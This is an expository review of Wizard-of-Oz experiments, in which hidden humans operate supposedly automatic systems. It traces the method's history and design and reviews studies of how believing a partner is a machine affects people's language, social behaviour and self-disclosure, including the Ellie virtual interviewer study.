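# What Wizard-of-Oz experiments show about trust in, and disclosure to, perceived machines

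## How a Wizard-of-Oz experiment works

In a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, people use a system they believe is automatic while a hidden human runs all or part of it. Engineers and psychologists began using the method in the 1970s and 1980s to try out computer programs that nobody could yet write. Researchers now also use it to study whether and how people treat a partner differently when they think it is a machine.

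In one early session at Johns Hopkins University, a volunteer with little or no experience of computers sat down at a keyboard and screen. (The volunteers included a Jesuit priest, a symphony conductor and an auto repair manager.) After a five-minute lesson that covered basics such as the ENTER key, the experimenter asked the volunteer to tell a calendar program, in ordinary English, about at least ten coming appointments. He said he would be in the next room watching the printout, and that the volunteer could call him on the intercom. The volunteer typed entries such as "tomorrow, call john at 7:30am", and replies appeared on the screen.

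The experimenter, Jeff Kelley, had two terminals in the next room. One was his own, and the other copied the volunteer's screen keystroke by keystroke, so he could read a message while the volunteer was still typing it. In the first round of the study there was no language program, and Kelley interpreted every message himself. In the second, he used an unfinished program and stepped in when it made a mistake. A few times, when a volunteer had locked the keyboard by typing in the wrong part of the screen, he quietly unlocked it from his side. According to Kelley's *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* (1984), none of the volunteers seriously doubted that a computer was acting alone, even though some of its "output" contained spelling mistakes.

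Kelley was the wizard, the hidden human who operates the system. His volunteers were dealing with a perceived machine, a partner they took for a machine, whatever actually controlled it. The frame is what the researcher tells participants about who or what controls their partner. The operator is the human or program that actually controls it. Kelley's volunteers had a machine frame and, in the first round, a human operator.

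Researchers simulate a talking computer because designers need to know how people will talk to it before it is built. Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg argue in *Wizard of Oz Studies* (1993) that watching people use existing programs doesn't help much, because people adapt to whatever limits they run into. Watching two people talk isn't enough either, since speakers adjust to the listener they think they have.

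### Where the method and its name come from

Green and Wei-Haas (1985), in *The Wizard of Oz*, a technical report from the University of Michigan, traced the method to the laboratory of the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis at Johns Hopkins. Of the several versions of the story they had come across, they judged the most likely to be the one from Gerald Weeks, a former research scientist at the laboratory. By his account, the idea arose in 1975 during the doctoral work of Michael Kelly (a different person from Jeff Kelley). The laboratory called it the "experimenter in the loop technique", but nobody fully carried it out then.

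IBM gave the first public presentation in 1981. John Gould and two colleagues asked people to dictate to a "listening typewriter", a machine well beyond the technology of the day, to see how much imperfection in speech recognition users would tolerate. A skilled typist in another room entered what they said, and the words in the machine's supposed vocabulary appeared on the speaker's screen one at a time. Saying "nuts" erased the last word, and saying "nuts 5" erased the last five.

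According to Green and Wei-Haas, Jeff Kelley's 1983 thesis then put the name in print. Someone at a graduate seminar had apparently asked what would happen if a participant saw the experimenter, and Kelley answered that this was what happened to Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. In L. Frank Baum's 1900 children's novel, the wizard turns out to be a man working a device behind a screen. In *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, Kelley (2018) dated the phrase to around 1980 and said a curtain had hidden him from his volunteers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz* (Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves, 2020) dates the first printed use to 1982, so the thesis may not have been first.

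The practice is older than the name. *Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud* (Pettersson and Wik, 2014) describes a 1971 study in which a human did part of the work of an airline ticket machine. It also describes a 1975 study in which a researcher named Malhotra let people type management questions in plain English to a "perfect" system and wrote the answers himself. Few participants realised this until he told them.

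### The working parts

Green and Wei-Haas also built a version that ran on two IBM personal computers joined by a cable. They gave it to a class of 38 students, mostly engineers, who worked in ten teams to design a home banking service that would let customers check balances, move money between accounts, pay bills and stop cheques. In the seven teams that used the package, a student sat at one computer and answered as the bank while a test user sat at the other, so the team did not have to program a bank.

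The test user needs a cover story that explains what they see without revealing the wizard. The Michigan teams found it best to explain little, because long explanations of the banking problem made the test seem less legitimate. Realistic materials, such as copies of people's own phone bills, helped. Some teams worked in the engineering library, where so many computers were in use that test users often didn't notice the experimenters at another machine in the same room. In an earlier Johns Hopkins study of a program for managing a checking account, participants read standard phrases aloud to "train" the computer to recognise their voices, although the recogniser was a person typing next door.

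A cover story usually comes with a task. If the instructions spell out what to ask for, participants will repeat the experimenter's phrases. Dahlbäck and colleagues therefore gave people open scenarios with several acceptable outcomes, such as choosing a holiday in the Greek islands.

The wizard needs a restricted set of replies because people, unlike computers, vary their wording, make typing errors and type slowly. At Michigan the wizard could assign a whole message, such as a welcome line or a menu, to a single function key, and typed freely only when a user did something unforeseen. Dahlbäck and colleagues prepared about forty pages of stored text for their travel system and used menus to reach it. Even so, they found advisory systems hard to simulate, because the wizard struggled to give the same answer to similar questions.

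Restricting what the wizard says is much easier than restricting what the wizard understands. Laurel Riek reviewed 54 robot experiments published between 2001 and 2011. Researchers constrained what the wizard could produce in 90.7 percent of them, but constrained what the wizard could recognise in only 11 percent, and just 3.7 percent reported measuring the wizard's errors. Participants in a typical study were therefore talking to a machine with limited speech and human comprehension, which no laboratory of the time could have built. To imitate a recogniser that gets 95 percent of words right, a wizard would have to get one word in twenty wrong, more or less at random. *Design by simulation* (1997), a section of the EAGLES handbook on spoken language systems, describes this as almost impossible to do by hand and suggests that the wizard type the words and let a program add the mistakes.

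Wizards struggle most with response time. For *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications*, Schlögl, Doherty and Luz (2024) interviewed 20 people who had run such studies. Nine named delay as a problem, more than named any other. Several Michigan teams shortened the wait by adding a second wizard, who helped look up the right reply on the code sheet and also noted the user's difficulties as they arose.

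The software didn't stop both sides from typing at once. When the wizard typed "ENTER SELECTION" while the user typed "pay from checking", the letters interleaved on both screens into a string that began "EpNaTy". Green and Wei-Haas admitted that such collisions made the simulation less credible, and proposed that later versions hold back each line until its writer had finished. The software could also garble stored messages. If the wizard had assigned "Found your account" to the letter f, the software expanded the f in a stored request to confirm, which came out as "Press ENTER to conFound your accountirm".

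Wizards still work under pressure, even with better equipment. In a session that Porcheron and colleagues recorded in 2019, a participant in a food chemistry laboratory told a robot vacuum cleaner to move forward and clean. The wizard, who sat in the same room posing as an observer, picked a half-written sentence on a laptop, typed "forward" into the gap, then pressed enter with one hand and started the robot from a tablet with the other. The synthetic voice replied a little over four seconds after the participant stopped speaking.

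A log records the exchange. The Michigan program saved every line with its sender and the number of seconds since the previous line. In the report's sample log, which comes from an invented session, menu lines sent by function key arrive one or two seconds apart, while a reply the wizard had to make up takes 25 seconds. Researchers can use such a log to check whether the supposed machine was slower or less consistent with some participants than with others.

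The researcher then runs a manipulation check, a question that tests whether participants believed what they were told, followed by a debriefing that explains the deception. The check comes first because someone who has just learned of the deception may well claim to have guessed it. Dahlbäck and colleagues did both in an interview after each session and offered to destroy the dialogue if the participant wished. The Michigan report describes neither step. It mentions that test users said they sometimes forgot they were not in touch with a real banking system, but this is weak evidence of belief, because they must have known that fact in order to forget it. They may have known only that no bank was involved, or they may have known about the student at the other keyboard.

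### Separating belief from performance

Frame and operator can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Operator: program | Operator: human |
|---|---|---|
| Frame: machine | Ordinary use of a computer (Kelley's last six volunteers, who used the finished calendar program) | A Wizard-of-Oz experiment (Kelley's first round, the Michigan banking tests) |
| Frame: human | A program that people take for a person | Ordinary conversation between people |

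To isolate belief, hold the operator fixed and change the frame. The same human answers everyone, and half the participants hear that they are dealing with a machine. To isolate the partner's performance, hold the frame fixed and change the operator: everyone hears "machine", and a program answers half of them. Write Y(frame, operator) for the average result in a cell. Then

belief effect = Y(machine, human) − Y(human, human)

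performance effect = Y(machine, program) − Y(machine, human)

Adding the two lines cancels the middle term and leaves Y(machine, program) − Y(human, human). This is the obvious comparison, between ordinary computer use and ordinary human conversation, but it combines both effects.

Comparing people who knowingly talk to a human with people who knowingly talk to a program can hide the effect of believing that a partner is a machine. In an invented example, participants rate from 0 to 10 how well their partner understood them. Those who talk to a human and know it average 6, those who talk to the same human but believe it is a machine average 5, and those who talk to a program and know it average 7. The belief lowers the rating by one point and the program's performance raises it by two, so the comparison shows only a one-point gain for the program. The experiment in *AI can help people feel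 heard* (2024) separated the actual source of a message from its presumed source and found that the two had opposite effects. AI-written messages made recipients feel more heard than human-written ones did, but recipients felt less heard once they realised that a message came from AI.

A study that tests only one condition has no second average to compare with the first. If the Michigan users had typed curtly, for example, they might have done so because they thought they were addressing a computer, or because the stored replies were curt and they picked up the same style. Testing more users in the same condition wouldn't show which explanation was right.

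Kelley filled two cells, both with the machine frame, but he ran them one after the other instead of assigning people at random, and by the time the program ran alone it also answered faster. Dahlbäck and colleagues filled the two cells in which a human answers. In their second set of dialogues, some participants knew a human was answering while others believed they were using a computer, which isolates the effect of belief. Adding the remaining cell, in which a program passes for a person, lets a researcher test whether belief matters as much when a program answers as when a human does.

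Comparing participants who are told they are talking to a machine with those told they are talking to a person measures the effect of what they were told. This equals the effect of what they believed only if they believed what they were told, so researchers use a manipulation check to test whether they did. The wizard must also behave the same way in both conditions, and the safest way to ensure this is to keep the wizard from knowing what each participant was told.

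### What the studies measure

Trust is an attitude in which a person expects a partner to do what they need, and is confident enough to accept some risk. For example, eight of the people Kelley interviewed said they were confident enough in the calendar's accuracy to trust it with their appointments. Reliance means acting on a machine's advice or direction, such as leaving for a meeting because the calendar lists it. A person's attitude and behavior can differ, since someone may praise a machine and still keep a paper diary.

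Over-trust means relying on a machine more than its reliability or intentions warrant. In its final test, Kelley's program stored three of 87 appointments wrongly without the user noticing. All three errors happened because one person typed times like "630" without a colon. A user who threw away their diary after one smooth session would have been over-trusting the program.

Self-disclosure is voluntarily telling a partner something about oneself. Dahlbäck and colleagues considered simulating a tax adviser but gave up the idea, partly because people were unwilling to disclose their own tax affairs in an experiment.

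Accountability means being open to blame and required to answer for an outcome. Three of Kelley's volunteers who hit software faults at first blamed their own typing rather than the computer. Kelley blamed failures of understanding on the program or, more properly, its designer.

Studies measure these outcomes on different scales, so researchers usually compare them using the effect size d, the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their group's mean, and pooling combines the two groups' standard deviations into one. In the invented example, the two groups who talked to a human averaged 6 and 5. If the standard deviation in each group is 2, then d = (6 − 5) / 2 = 0.5. If the scores are also bell-shaped, the average person in the higher group scores above about 69 percent of the lower group.

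A value of d doesn't show how certain the result is. With ten people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval around a d of 0.5 runs from roughly −0.4 to 1.4, so the result is consistent with either no effect or a very large one.

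## How people talk to a partner they take for a computer

Researchers ran the early simulations to answer design questions, such as whether office workers would dictate letters to a machine. What they learned about how people address a supposed computer was mostly incidental. Careful comparisons with a supposed human came later and contributed to a dispute about whether being told that a partner is a computer or a human changes social behaviour at all.

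### Listening typewriters and a calendar

John Gould and his colleagues published the full account of their simulated listening typewriter in 1983. They had people dictate letters either one word at a time or in continuous speech, to a machine with either a limited or an unlimited vocabulary. They concluded that people could probably compose letters this way at least as efficiently as by traditional methods.

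The hidden typist's speed complicates that result. Newell, Arnott and Dye (1987) pointed out in *A Full Speed Speech Simulation of Speech Recognition Machines* that a good typist manages 60 to 70 words a minute, while people usually talk at 150 to 200. Anyone dictating to Gould's machine had to slow down for the typist, and a researcher could mistake this for the way people naturally address a computer. Their group at Dundee therefore used an operator trained on a Palantype, a shorthand keyboard that can keep up with normal speech, and a computer that turned the shorthand into ordinary spelling.

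Murray, Arnott and colleagues, in *Experiments with a Full-Speed Speech-Driven Word Processor* (1990), used this equipment to repeat part of Gould's experiment. People still wrote slowly, producing 7.9 words of finished text a minute, fewer than Gould's participants. Only 38 percent of the words they spoke ended up in the document. They tended to dictate a word or two at a time, apparently to avoid making corrections with a crude editor.

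If so, people should speak faster once they stop worrying about corrections. In a second experiment the researchers told 22 students to ignore errors, and they did speak faster than the earlier group. But they spoke 27.0 words a minute with editing commands and only 21.5 without them, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. The students seem to have been more careful when they couldn't undo a mistake. Even with editing commands, they produced only 10.9 words of finished text a minute, against 17.9 when they wrote by hand.

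Half the participants in the first Dundee experiment knew about the shorthand operator, and the rest thought a machine was recognising their speech. The operator did the same job for everyone, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of that belief. Those who knew about the operator rated the system higher and were more impressed by it. Murray and colleagues don't report the size of the difference or explain it, but people may be more forgiving of mistakes when they know a person is making them.

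In a later experiment, 20 people looked at pairs of paragraphs and spoke the commands that would turn one into the other. Nothing on the screen changed, so they couldn't have picked up a style from the machine's responses. They could use any wording, but most used a standard command format, and few thought they had used natural language. Across the series of experiments, people using a system that supposedly understood English tended to settle on a small set of commands and to drop articles, conjunctions and prepositions.

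Kelley's volunteers, who typed to his calendar program, also kept to a small vocabulary. After ten one-hour sessions the program's dictionary had almost stopped growing, and the average person used fewer than two words that nobody else used. This surprised Kelley, because an earlier study had found that people solving problems together shared very little vocabulary. He suggested that calendars might be a more familiar subject, or that people "normalize" their language for a machine by avoiding uncommon words. His data can't show which explanation is right, because none of his volunteers knowingly typed to a human.

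The users' vocabulary was limited, but their grammar could be untidy, as in the entry "Wed meet in room 2-3 from 4 til 5". Their words were still predictable enough for a very simple program to handle. In the final test, with six new users and no wizard, it handled between 86 and 97 percent of requests correctly, with the lower figure counting every unnecessary request for clarification as a failure. Seven of the volunteers mentioned modelling some of their entries on the program's own phrasing.

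### Simpler language, and other reasons for it

Dahlbäck and colleagues argue that speakers adjust to their supposed listener because they want to be understood with as little effort as possible. Even four-year-olds adjust to their listener. Speakers also adjust for social reasons. People often say "could you tell me" instead of "tell me" to avoid imposing on someone, and they may not bother if they think there is no one to impose on.

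Richards and Underwood reported in 1984 that people who thought they were talking to a computer spoke more slowly, used a narrower vocabulary and fewer ambiguous pronouns, and asked more direct questions.

It is harder to show that people simplify their language because they believe they are talking to a computer. Jönsson and Dahlbäck, in *Talking to a computer is not like talking to your best friend* (1988), review an experiment in which 32 graduate students typed questions about a statistics program to a supposed computer adviser. Pronouns were rare, and half the students' utterances contained elaborate noun phrases such as "a record of the listing of the names of the features". The adviser, a hidden human, hardly ever rejected or misunderstood anything. Raymonde Guindon and her colleagues, who ran the experiment, concluded that the students' prior beliefs had shaped their language, since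 the students had met almost no failures that could have made them cautious.

Jönsson and Dahlbäck objected that Guindon's team hadn't reported how formal the adviser's own messages were, so the students may have been copying the adviser's style. Typing also affects how people write. In a study by Reilly that Jönsson and Dahlbäck review, 26 people typed to an expert they knew was human. More than half of their messages were ill-formed, many of them misspelled or fragmentary, and they almost never sent the small acknowledgements that keep ordinary conversation going. Reilly called this telegraphic style "computerese".

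Studies of speech avoid the keyboard problem but have problems of their own. Luzzati and Neel (1987) recorded callers to a French train timetable service, who first made their request to a human operator and then repeated it to what they believed was a machine. They were actually talking to the same operator, speaking through a vocoder, a device that processes the voice. Using real callers is a great advantage over giving students invented errands. But each caller had already practised the request once, so a neater second version could be due to rehearsal as much as to the belief that they were talking to a machine.

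Fraser and Gilbert (1991), in *Effects of system voice quality on user utterances in speech dialogue systems*, collected 100 flight enquiries between people and used them to write scenarios for 100 simulated ones. They didn't tell participants who or what would answer, and the participants concluded that it was a computer. The participants' speech was generally easier for a program to analyse than speech in the human conversations. Here, too, the groups differed in more than belief, because the participants were acting out scenarios and may have spoken differently from people who needed a flight.

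The best-controlled of these speech studies found the fewest differences. Amalberti, Carbonell and Falzon (1993), in *User representations of computer systems in human-computer speech interaction*, had 12 people ask a remote "travel agent" about flights in three weekly sessions. Six believed the agent was a computer and six knew it was a human. The same person answered everyone, under identical conditions. The computer group controlled and simplified their language more, and produced more utterances. The two groups didn't differ significantly on most structural features of their language, or on most features of how they used it in context.

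With six people in each group, though, a standard test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if d is about 1.8, which is very large, so the study can't rule out moderate differences. It does suggest that people's habits with a supposed machine last. Over the three weeks, both groups became more concise, but only those who knew they were talking to a human changed how they solved the travel problems. Amalberti and colleagues attributed this contrast to what each group thought its partner could do.

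People could also be quite wrong about a computer's abilities. Dahlbäck and colleagues asked their participants which aspects of language would be hardest for a computer to handle. They most often named spelling correction and large vocabularies, and nobody mentioned pronouns or the need to follow a conversation. They had typed accordingly, with few spelling mistakes but many requests that made sense only in light of earlier ones, which were hard for programs of the time to interpret.

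### Copying the computer's words

People in ordinary conversation tend to reuse each other's terms. If one person calls a bench a "seat", the other is more likely to call it a seat too. Some of this is probably automatic, because a word they have just heard comes to mind more easily. They may also copy a word on purpose, since a partner who has used it must know it.

Branigan, Pickering and colleagues distinguished between these explanations in *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (2011), which reports five experiments. Participants took turns with a partner naming pictures and picking out the picture the other had named. The experimenters told some participants that the partner was a person and others that it was a computer, but the partner's words were always scripted. If people copied a partner's words purely automatically, this label would make no difference. Participants copied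 both kinds of partner, but they copied the supposed computer more. They also copied a computer more when the experimenters presented it as less capable.

The comparison between two computers is especially informative because participants believe they are talking to a machine in both cases. It suggests that people copy a machine's words largely because they doubt it will understand different ones. If so, copying should decline as people come to expect better machines, though not to zero, since people also copy each other.

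### Are computers social actors?

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people treat computers much as they treat each other. Researchers call this the "computers are social actors" view. The view doesn't assume that people believe computers have feelings. Nass proposed that people respond "mindlessly" to social cues, such as conversational language, without considering where the cues come from.

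Nass and his colleagues tested whether people treat computers as they treat each other. They took an established finding about how people treat each other and repeated the experiment with a computer in place of one of the people. In one well-known experiment, people rated a computer tutor more favourably when they did so in its presence, just as they might soften their criticism of a teacher to her face.

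This shows that people apply some social rules to computers, but not that they apply them as strongly as they do to humans, which would require a comparison group who think they are dealing with a human. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, observe that many of the studies had no such group, and that those that did usually found weaker social behaviour toward the computer.

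In *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), Shechtman and Horowitz asked 130 students to imagine a plane crash in the desert and rank 12 salvaged items, such as a flashlight and a mirror, by their value for survival. Each student then discussed the ranking with a partner by typing. The experimenter told some students that their partner was a computer program, and the others that it was the fellow student they had just met. A program answered everyone, choosing each reply according to whether it ranked the item higher or lower than the student did. The experiment therefore fills the two cells in the program column of the earlier table. It isn't strictly a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, but it isolates the effect of what people believe about their partner in the same way.

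Students wrote more to the supposed human and spent longer doing it. The largest difference was in what Shechtman and Horowitz call relationship statements, which include compliments, agreement, advice, questions to the partner and remarks about oneself. Together with hostile remarks, these averaged 11.9 per conversation with a supposed human and 2.8 with a supposed computer. Two coders read the transcripts before they had any list of things to look for, and correctly guessed whether the partner had been labeled human or computer 78.7 percent of the time.

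The label also changed how students reacted to a bossy partner. Half of them received bossy replies ("Put it higher") and half received tentative ones with the same content. Students answered a bossy "human" with more advice and commands of their own, but a bossy "computer" had no such effect. Hostility was rare except among assertive students who believed their bossy partner was human. Those students averaged nearly three hostile remarks each. People thus reserved sarcasm, as well as good manners, for partners they believed were human.

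Uneven exclusions can't explain the difference between the groups. Shechtman and Horowitz dropped ten students who doubted the human label and only two who doubted the computer label. Including the ten would have lowered the human group's average only from 11.9 to about 10.7, even if they had all behaved like the average student in the computer group. A more serious concern is that the supposed human was a particular student in the next room, whom participants had just met and might meet again on the way out. Some of the extra friendliness may have been for that person, and participants might have shown less to a "human" who was only a name on a screen.

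Aharoni and Fridlund tested a situation in which the partner had power over the participant. Forty students sat a mock job interview in which a voice asked them ten questions over computer speakers. Half believed the interviewer was a person in another laboratory, and half believed it was an artificially intelligent program. Everyone heard the same recording of a man, filtered to imitate an internet connection, while a hidden camera filmed their faces. At the end the interviewer accepted or rejected them, as the experimenters had planned in advance.

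Students smiled more at the supposedly human interviewer and more often kept talking to fill the silence after an answer. Yet they rated the two interviewers about equally likeable and expert, and their ratings depended on whether they had got the job. Aharoni and Fridlund interpret the smiles and extra talk as impression management, meaning efforts to be seen favourably, which make more sense if a person is judging them.

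The table gives the size of these effects, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. A positive d means that participants showed more of the behaviour when they thought their partner was human.

| Behaviour | Supposed computer | Supposed human | d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per comment (Shechtman and Horowitz) | 27.9 | 34.9 | 0.55 (0.20 to 0.90) |
| Seconds per comment (Shechtman and Horowitz) | 71.8 | 89.0 | 0.64 (0.29 to 1.00) |
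| Relationship and hostile statements (Shechtman and Horowitz) | 2.8 | 11.9 | 1.24 (0.86 to 1.61) |
| Smiling, scored 0 to 1 (Aharoni and Fridlund) | 0.084 | 0.132 | 0.69 (0.06 to 1.33) |
| Filling silences, scored 0 to 1 (Aharoni and Fridlund) | 0.280 | 0.472 | 0.93 (0.28 to 1.58) |

The interview results are weaker than they look because Aharoni and Fridlund analysed only two of the fifteen kinds of behaviour the judges coded. They dropped the other thirteen because the scores were too unevenly distributed, the judges disagreed, or the sample was too small. The manipulation check also showed that students believed the computer label much more than the human one, with average ratings of 0.90 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 (disbelief) to 1 (belief). Aharoni and Fridlund reply that the two groups still behaved differently, so doubt did not cancel the effect. That is reasonable, but it leaves open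 whether the label would have a larger effect if people fully believed it, or whether some of the talking came from students who were unsure whether their partner was a human or a computer.

### When behaviour matters more than the label

Astrid von der Pütten and her colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *"It doesn't matter what you are!"* (2010). Participants talked to a virtual character. The researchers varied whether participants believed a person or a program controlled it, and whether it gave signs of listening, such as nods. Participants' beliefs about who or what controlled the character barely affected how they judged it or behaved toward it, but the signs of listening affected both. The team took this as support for Nass's account, in which cues trigger social responses whatever their source.

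The results are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest. Shechtman and Horowitz's partner communicated only by text, and Aharoni and Fridlund's was a flattened voice with no face, so participants had little except the label to go on. Aharoni and Fridlund suggest that a partner labelled "human" doesn't need realistic looks or speech, whereas one labelled "computer" needs much richer cues to be treated the same way. This follows a theory by Jim Blascovich and colleagues, who proposed that a supposed person always has strong social influence, while a supposed program has it only if it behaves realistically enough. The theory predicts that a responsive character will reduce the label's effect. It fits von der Pütten's result less well when the character doesn't respond, since the label should then have mattered a good deal.

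Pooling experiments can reveal a modest effect that a single experiment misses. In *Avatars Versus Agents* (2015), Jesse Fox and colleagues combined experiments that compared avatars, digital figures that participants believed a person controlled, with agents, which they believed a program controlled. On average, avatars had more social influence. This counts against the strong claim that it makes no difference whether people think they are dealing with a person or a program, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that people respond socially to computers. Even Shechtman and Horowitz's students made an average of 2.8 relationship or hostile remarks to a partner they believed was only a program.

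### Expectations that belong to their time

People have expectations of a machine before it has done anything, which researchers who study voice assistants call a partner model. *What Do We See in Them?* (2021) divides this model into three parts: how competent and dependable the system seems, how human-like it seems, and how flexible its thinking seems. The early simulations mainly reveal beliefs about competence. One of Kelley's volunteers, a psychiatrist, told him, "I guess I don't expect a whole lot of sophistication from a computer."

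In 1984 it was sensible to expect little understanding from a computer, since a real program might well fail on a missing colon. Clipped commands, rare pronouns and heavy copying of the computer's wording all look like precautions against a listener that understands little. People have less need of them if they regularly send a chatbot half-finished sentences and get sensible answers. Branigan's comparison of more and less capable computers is the best evidence that people relax these precautions when they expect more of the computer, so the language studies of the 1980s and 1990s are a poor guide to how people phrase things for current assistants.

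The social differences are less clearly tied to old technology. Shechtman and Horowitz found that students considered the two supposed partners equally expert, so doubts about the computer's knowledge of desert survival can't explain why they gave it fewer compliments. But a student in 2003 could reasonably assume that even an expert program would neither appreciate thanks nor take offence. Measuring how much of the gap comes from that assumption would require an experiment that varies both the label and the program's apparent social understanding, as Branigan's team varied both the label and apparent ability with words.

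## A clinical interview that varied only who was said to be listening

In 2014 Gratch, Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California published *It's Only a Computer*, an experiment that fills all four cells of the frame-and-operator table. Participants sat alone in front of a screen and talked to Ellie, an animated woman who asked about their sleep, mood and families. A program ran Ellie in some sessions and hidden humans ran her in others. In both kinds of session, the researchers told some participants that Ellie was automatic and others that a person was controlling her. They expected people who thought they were talking to a program to worry less about being judged. Patients who worry about being judged may keep quiet about things a doctor needs to know, such as drug use or suicidal thoughts.

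### Presence, belief and rapport

Gratch and colleagues start from three influences on how honestly people answer. Mere presence is having another person in the room. Mere belief is thinking that another human is observing one's answers at that moment, even with nobody in the room. Rapport is the feeling of ease and connection that a good listener creates. Presence and belief should make people more guarded, and rapport should make them more open.

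Older survey methods remove these influences in different combinations. In a technique used by Turner and colleagues, an interviewer asks each question aloud and the respondent writes the answer on a sheet that goes into a sealed envelope. The interviewer doesn't see the answers, and people respond more honestly than in an ordinary interview. A questionnaire filled in alone removes the interviewer too, and people admit to more drinking, drug use and sexual partners. But it also removes rapport, because nobody is there to nod or sound sympathetic. Gratch and colleagues hoped that a virtual human could provide rapport without a person listening.

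Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, pooled 39 experiments published between 1969 and 1994 that compared computer forms with interviews or paper forms. People disclosed more on the computer, with an average effect size (d) of 0.33, or 0.21 without six outlying studies. The average was 0.62 in comparisons with face-to-face interviews and 0.20 in comparisons with paper forms. Most of the advantage over an interview therefore seems to come from removing the interviewer, though the comparison is rough because the two averages come largely from different studies.

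The effect was larger for sensitive questions (0.35) than for others (0.16), as expected if people fear being judged. It also shrank over time, from an average of 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 to significantly less in those from 1992 to 1994. Weisband and Kiesler suspected this was because people had become more familiar with computers, but students, who presumably knew computers best, didn't show a smaller effect than other adults. According to *The Influence of Social Desirability on Sexual Behavior Surveys*, recent meta-analyses of web-based questionnaires find no reduction in socially desirable answering on computers.

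Weisband and Kiesler also describe an experiment by Sproull and colleagues in which people revealed less to a computer "counselor" with a talking face than to one that communicated by text. This is a difficulty for designers of virtual interviewers, because a face may help to create rapport but may also remind people that they are being interviewed.

### What the wizards did and what the program did

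Ellie was part of SimSensei, a project to develop virtual interviewers that could help screen people for depression and post-traumatic stress. She began with small talk ("Where are you from originally?"), moved on to symptoms ("How easy is it for you to get a good night's sleep?") and finished with more cheerful questions, such as what the participant was most proud of.

Two wizards ran the human-operated version, because one person had trouble coordinating Ellie's speech with her gestures. DeVault, Artstein and colleagues (2014) explain in *SimSensei Kiosk* that the wizards chose from 191 stored utterances and 23 nonverbal behaviours. The utterances included 87 questions, 26 prompts to say more, and 25 expressions of empathy such as "that's great" and "I'm sorry". Ellie asked the questions in a broadly fixed order. The wizards decided when she started speaking, whether she followed up an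 answer or offered sympathy, and when she nodded or smiled. Software worked out the detailed movements.

The team then used records of the wizards' choices to build a program that could run Ellie alone. It had about 100 utterances and understood much less than the wizards did. In one exchange, Ellie asked how a participant had been feeling, and the participant answered, "Not good at all". Because the answer lasted less than four seconds, the program prompted the participant to say more. The participant then talked about getting out of prison and feeling that life was not where it should be. The program averaged the emotional scores of the individual words, got a negative result, and played "I'm sorry". It never expressed surprise, because choosing the right moment would have required it to understand the answers much better.

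So participants heard much the same lines whether a person or a computer controlled Ellie. The main difference was how well Ellie's responses fitted what participants had just said.

### Two introductions to the same interviewer

Before the interview, an experimenter explained the system aloud, with pictures. In the computer frame, participants heard that Ellie "uses artificial intelligence to have a conversation with you", recognises speech and chooses her replies with a series of equations. In the human frame, they heard that she was "like a puppet" and that a colleague in another room would "be able to see and hear you on this screen" and would choose from a set of recorded questions and responses. The experimenter assured both groups that the system preserved their anonymity and that nobody else would be in the room.

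Afterwards participants completed three questionnaires. One measured fear of negative evaluation, with statements such as being afraid that Ellie would notice their shortcomings. Gratch and colleagues treat this as a measure of the fear of self-disclosure. Another measured socially desirable responding, with separate scores for impression management and self-deception, meaning flattering beliefs that people sincerely hold about themselves ("I am a completely rational person"). The third measured the system's usability on a scale from 0 to 100.

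### From 239 recruits to 145

Gratch and colleagues recruited 239 adults through Craigslist. The wizards were not supposed to know which frame a participant had heard, and the researchers excluded 21 sessions in which they found out. They also excluded everyone who failed the manipulation check, which asked whether a computer or a human had controlled Ellie. This left 154 people, 77 in each frame. Wizards had controlled Ellie for 57 of them, and the program had controlled Ellie for the other 97.

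Gratch and colleagues don't state how many people failed the check, but the totals imply 64 of the 218 left after the first step, or 29 percent, if there were no other reasons for exclusion. The program broke down in nine sessions, and subtracting those from the remaining 154 leaves 145. This fits the published statistics, since most of the tests have 141 degrees of freedom, which is the number of participants minus one for each of the four cell averages the analysis estimates. Eleven people didn't complete the fear questionnaire, so that result is based on 134 people.

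Dropping people who didn't believe the frame is reasonable because the theory is about belief. But the researchers dropped them after random assignment, so the remaining groups may differ in more than what they were told. For example, people in the human frame who noticed clumsy replies might have decided that a program was responsible and failed the check, which would have left the less suspicious people in that group.

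### A small effect with a misprinted size

The table gives the average total scores, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error measures how uncertain an average is.

| Measure | Human frame | Computer frame | Program operating | Wizards operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of negative evaluation | 18.61 (0.63) | 16.54 (0.69) | 17.95 (0.53) | 17.19 (0.76) |
| Impression management | 59.76 (1.16) | 56.29 (1.33) | 58.38 (1.08) | 57.68 (1.39) |
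| Self-deception | 68.59 (1.08) | 66.72 (1.24) | 66.29 (1.01) | 69.03 (1.30) |
| Usability | 68.54 (1.44) | 72.46 (1.64) | 67.16 (1.34) | 73.85 (1.72) |

People who thought Ellie was automatic reported less fear of being judged and less impression management. They also found the system slightly more usable, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

For fear of negative evaluation, Gratch and colleagues print an effect size of d = 0.75. That would be a fairly large effect, but it doesn't fit their other numbers. Their test produces a statistic called F, which compares the difference between groups with the variation inside them. With two groups of n people each,

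F = d² × n / 2

The total number of people is N = 2n, so F = d² × N / 4 and d = 2√(F/N). The degrees of freedom, df, are only slightly fewer than the number of people, which gives a convenient approximation:

d ≈ 2√(F/df)

For fear, F is 4.90 with 130 degrees of freedom, so d is about 2√(4.90/130) = 0.39. The same formula gives values close to the other three effect sizes.

| Effect | F | df | Printed d | Recalculated d |
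|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame on fear of negative evaluation | 4.90 | 130 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Frame on impression management | 3.88 | 141 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Frame on usability | 3.23 | 141 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Operator on usability | 9.42 | 141 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

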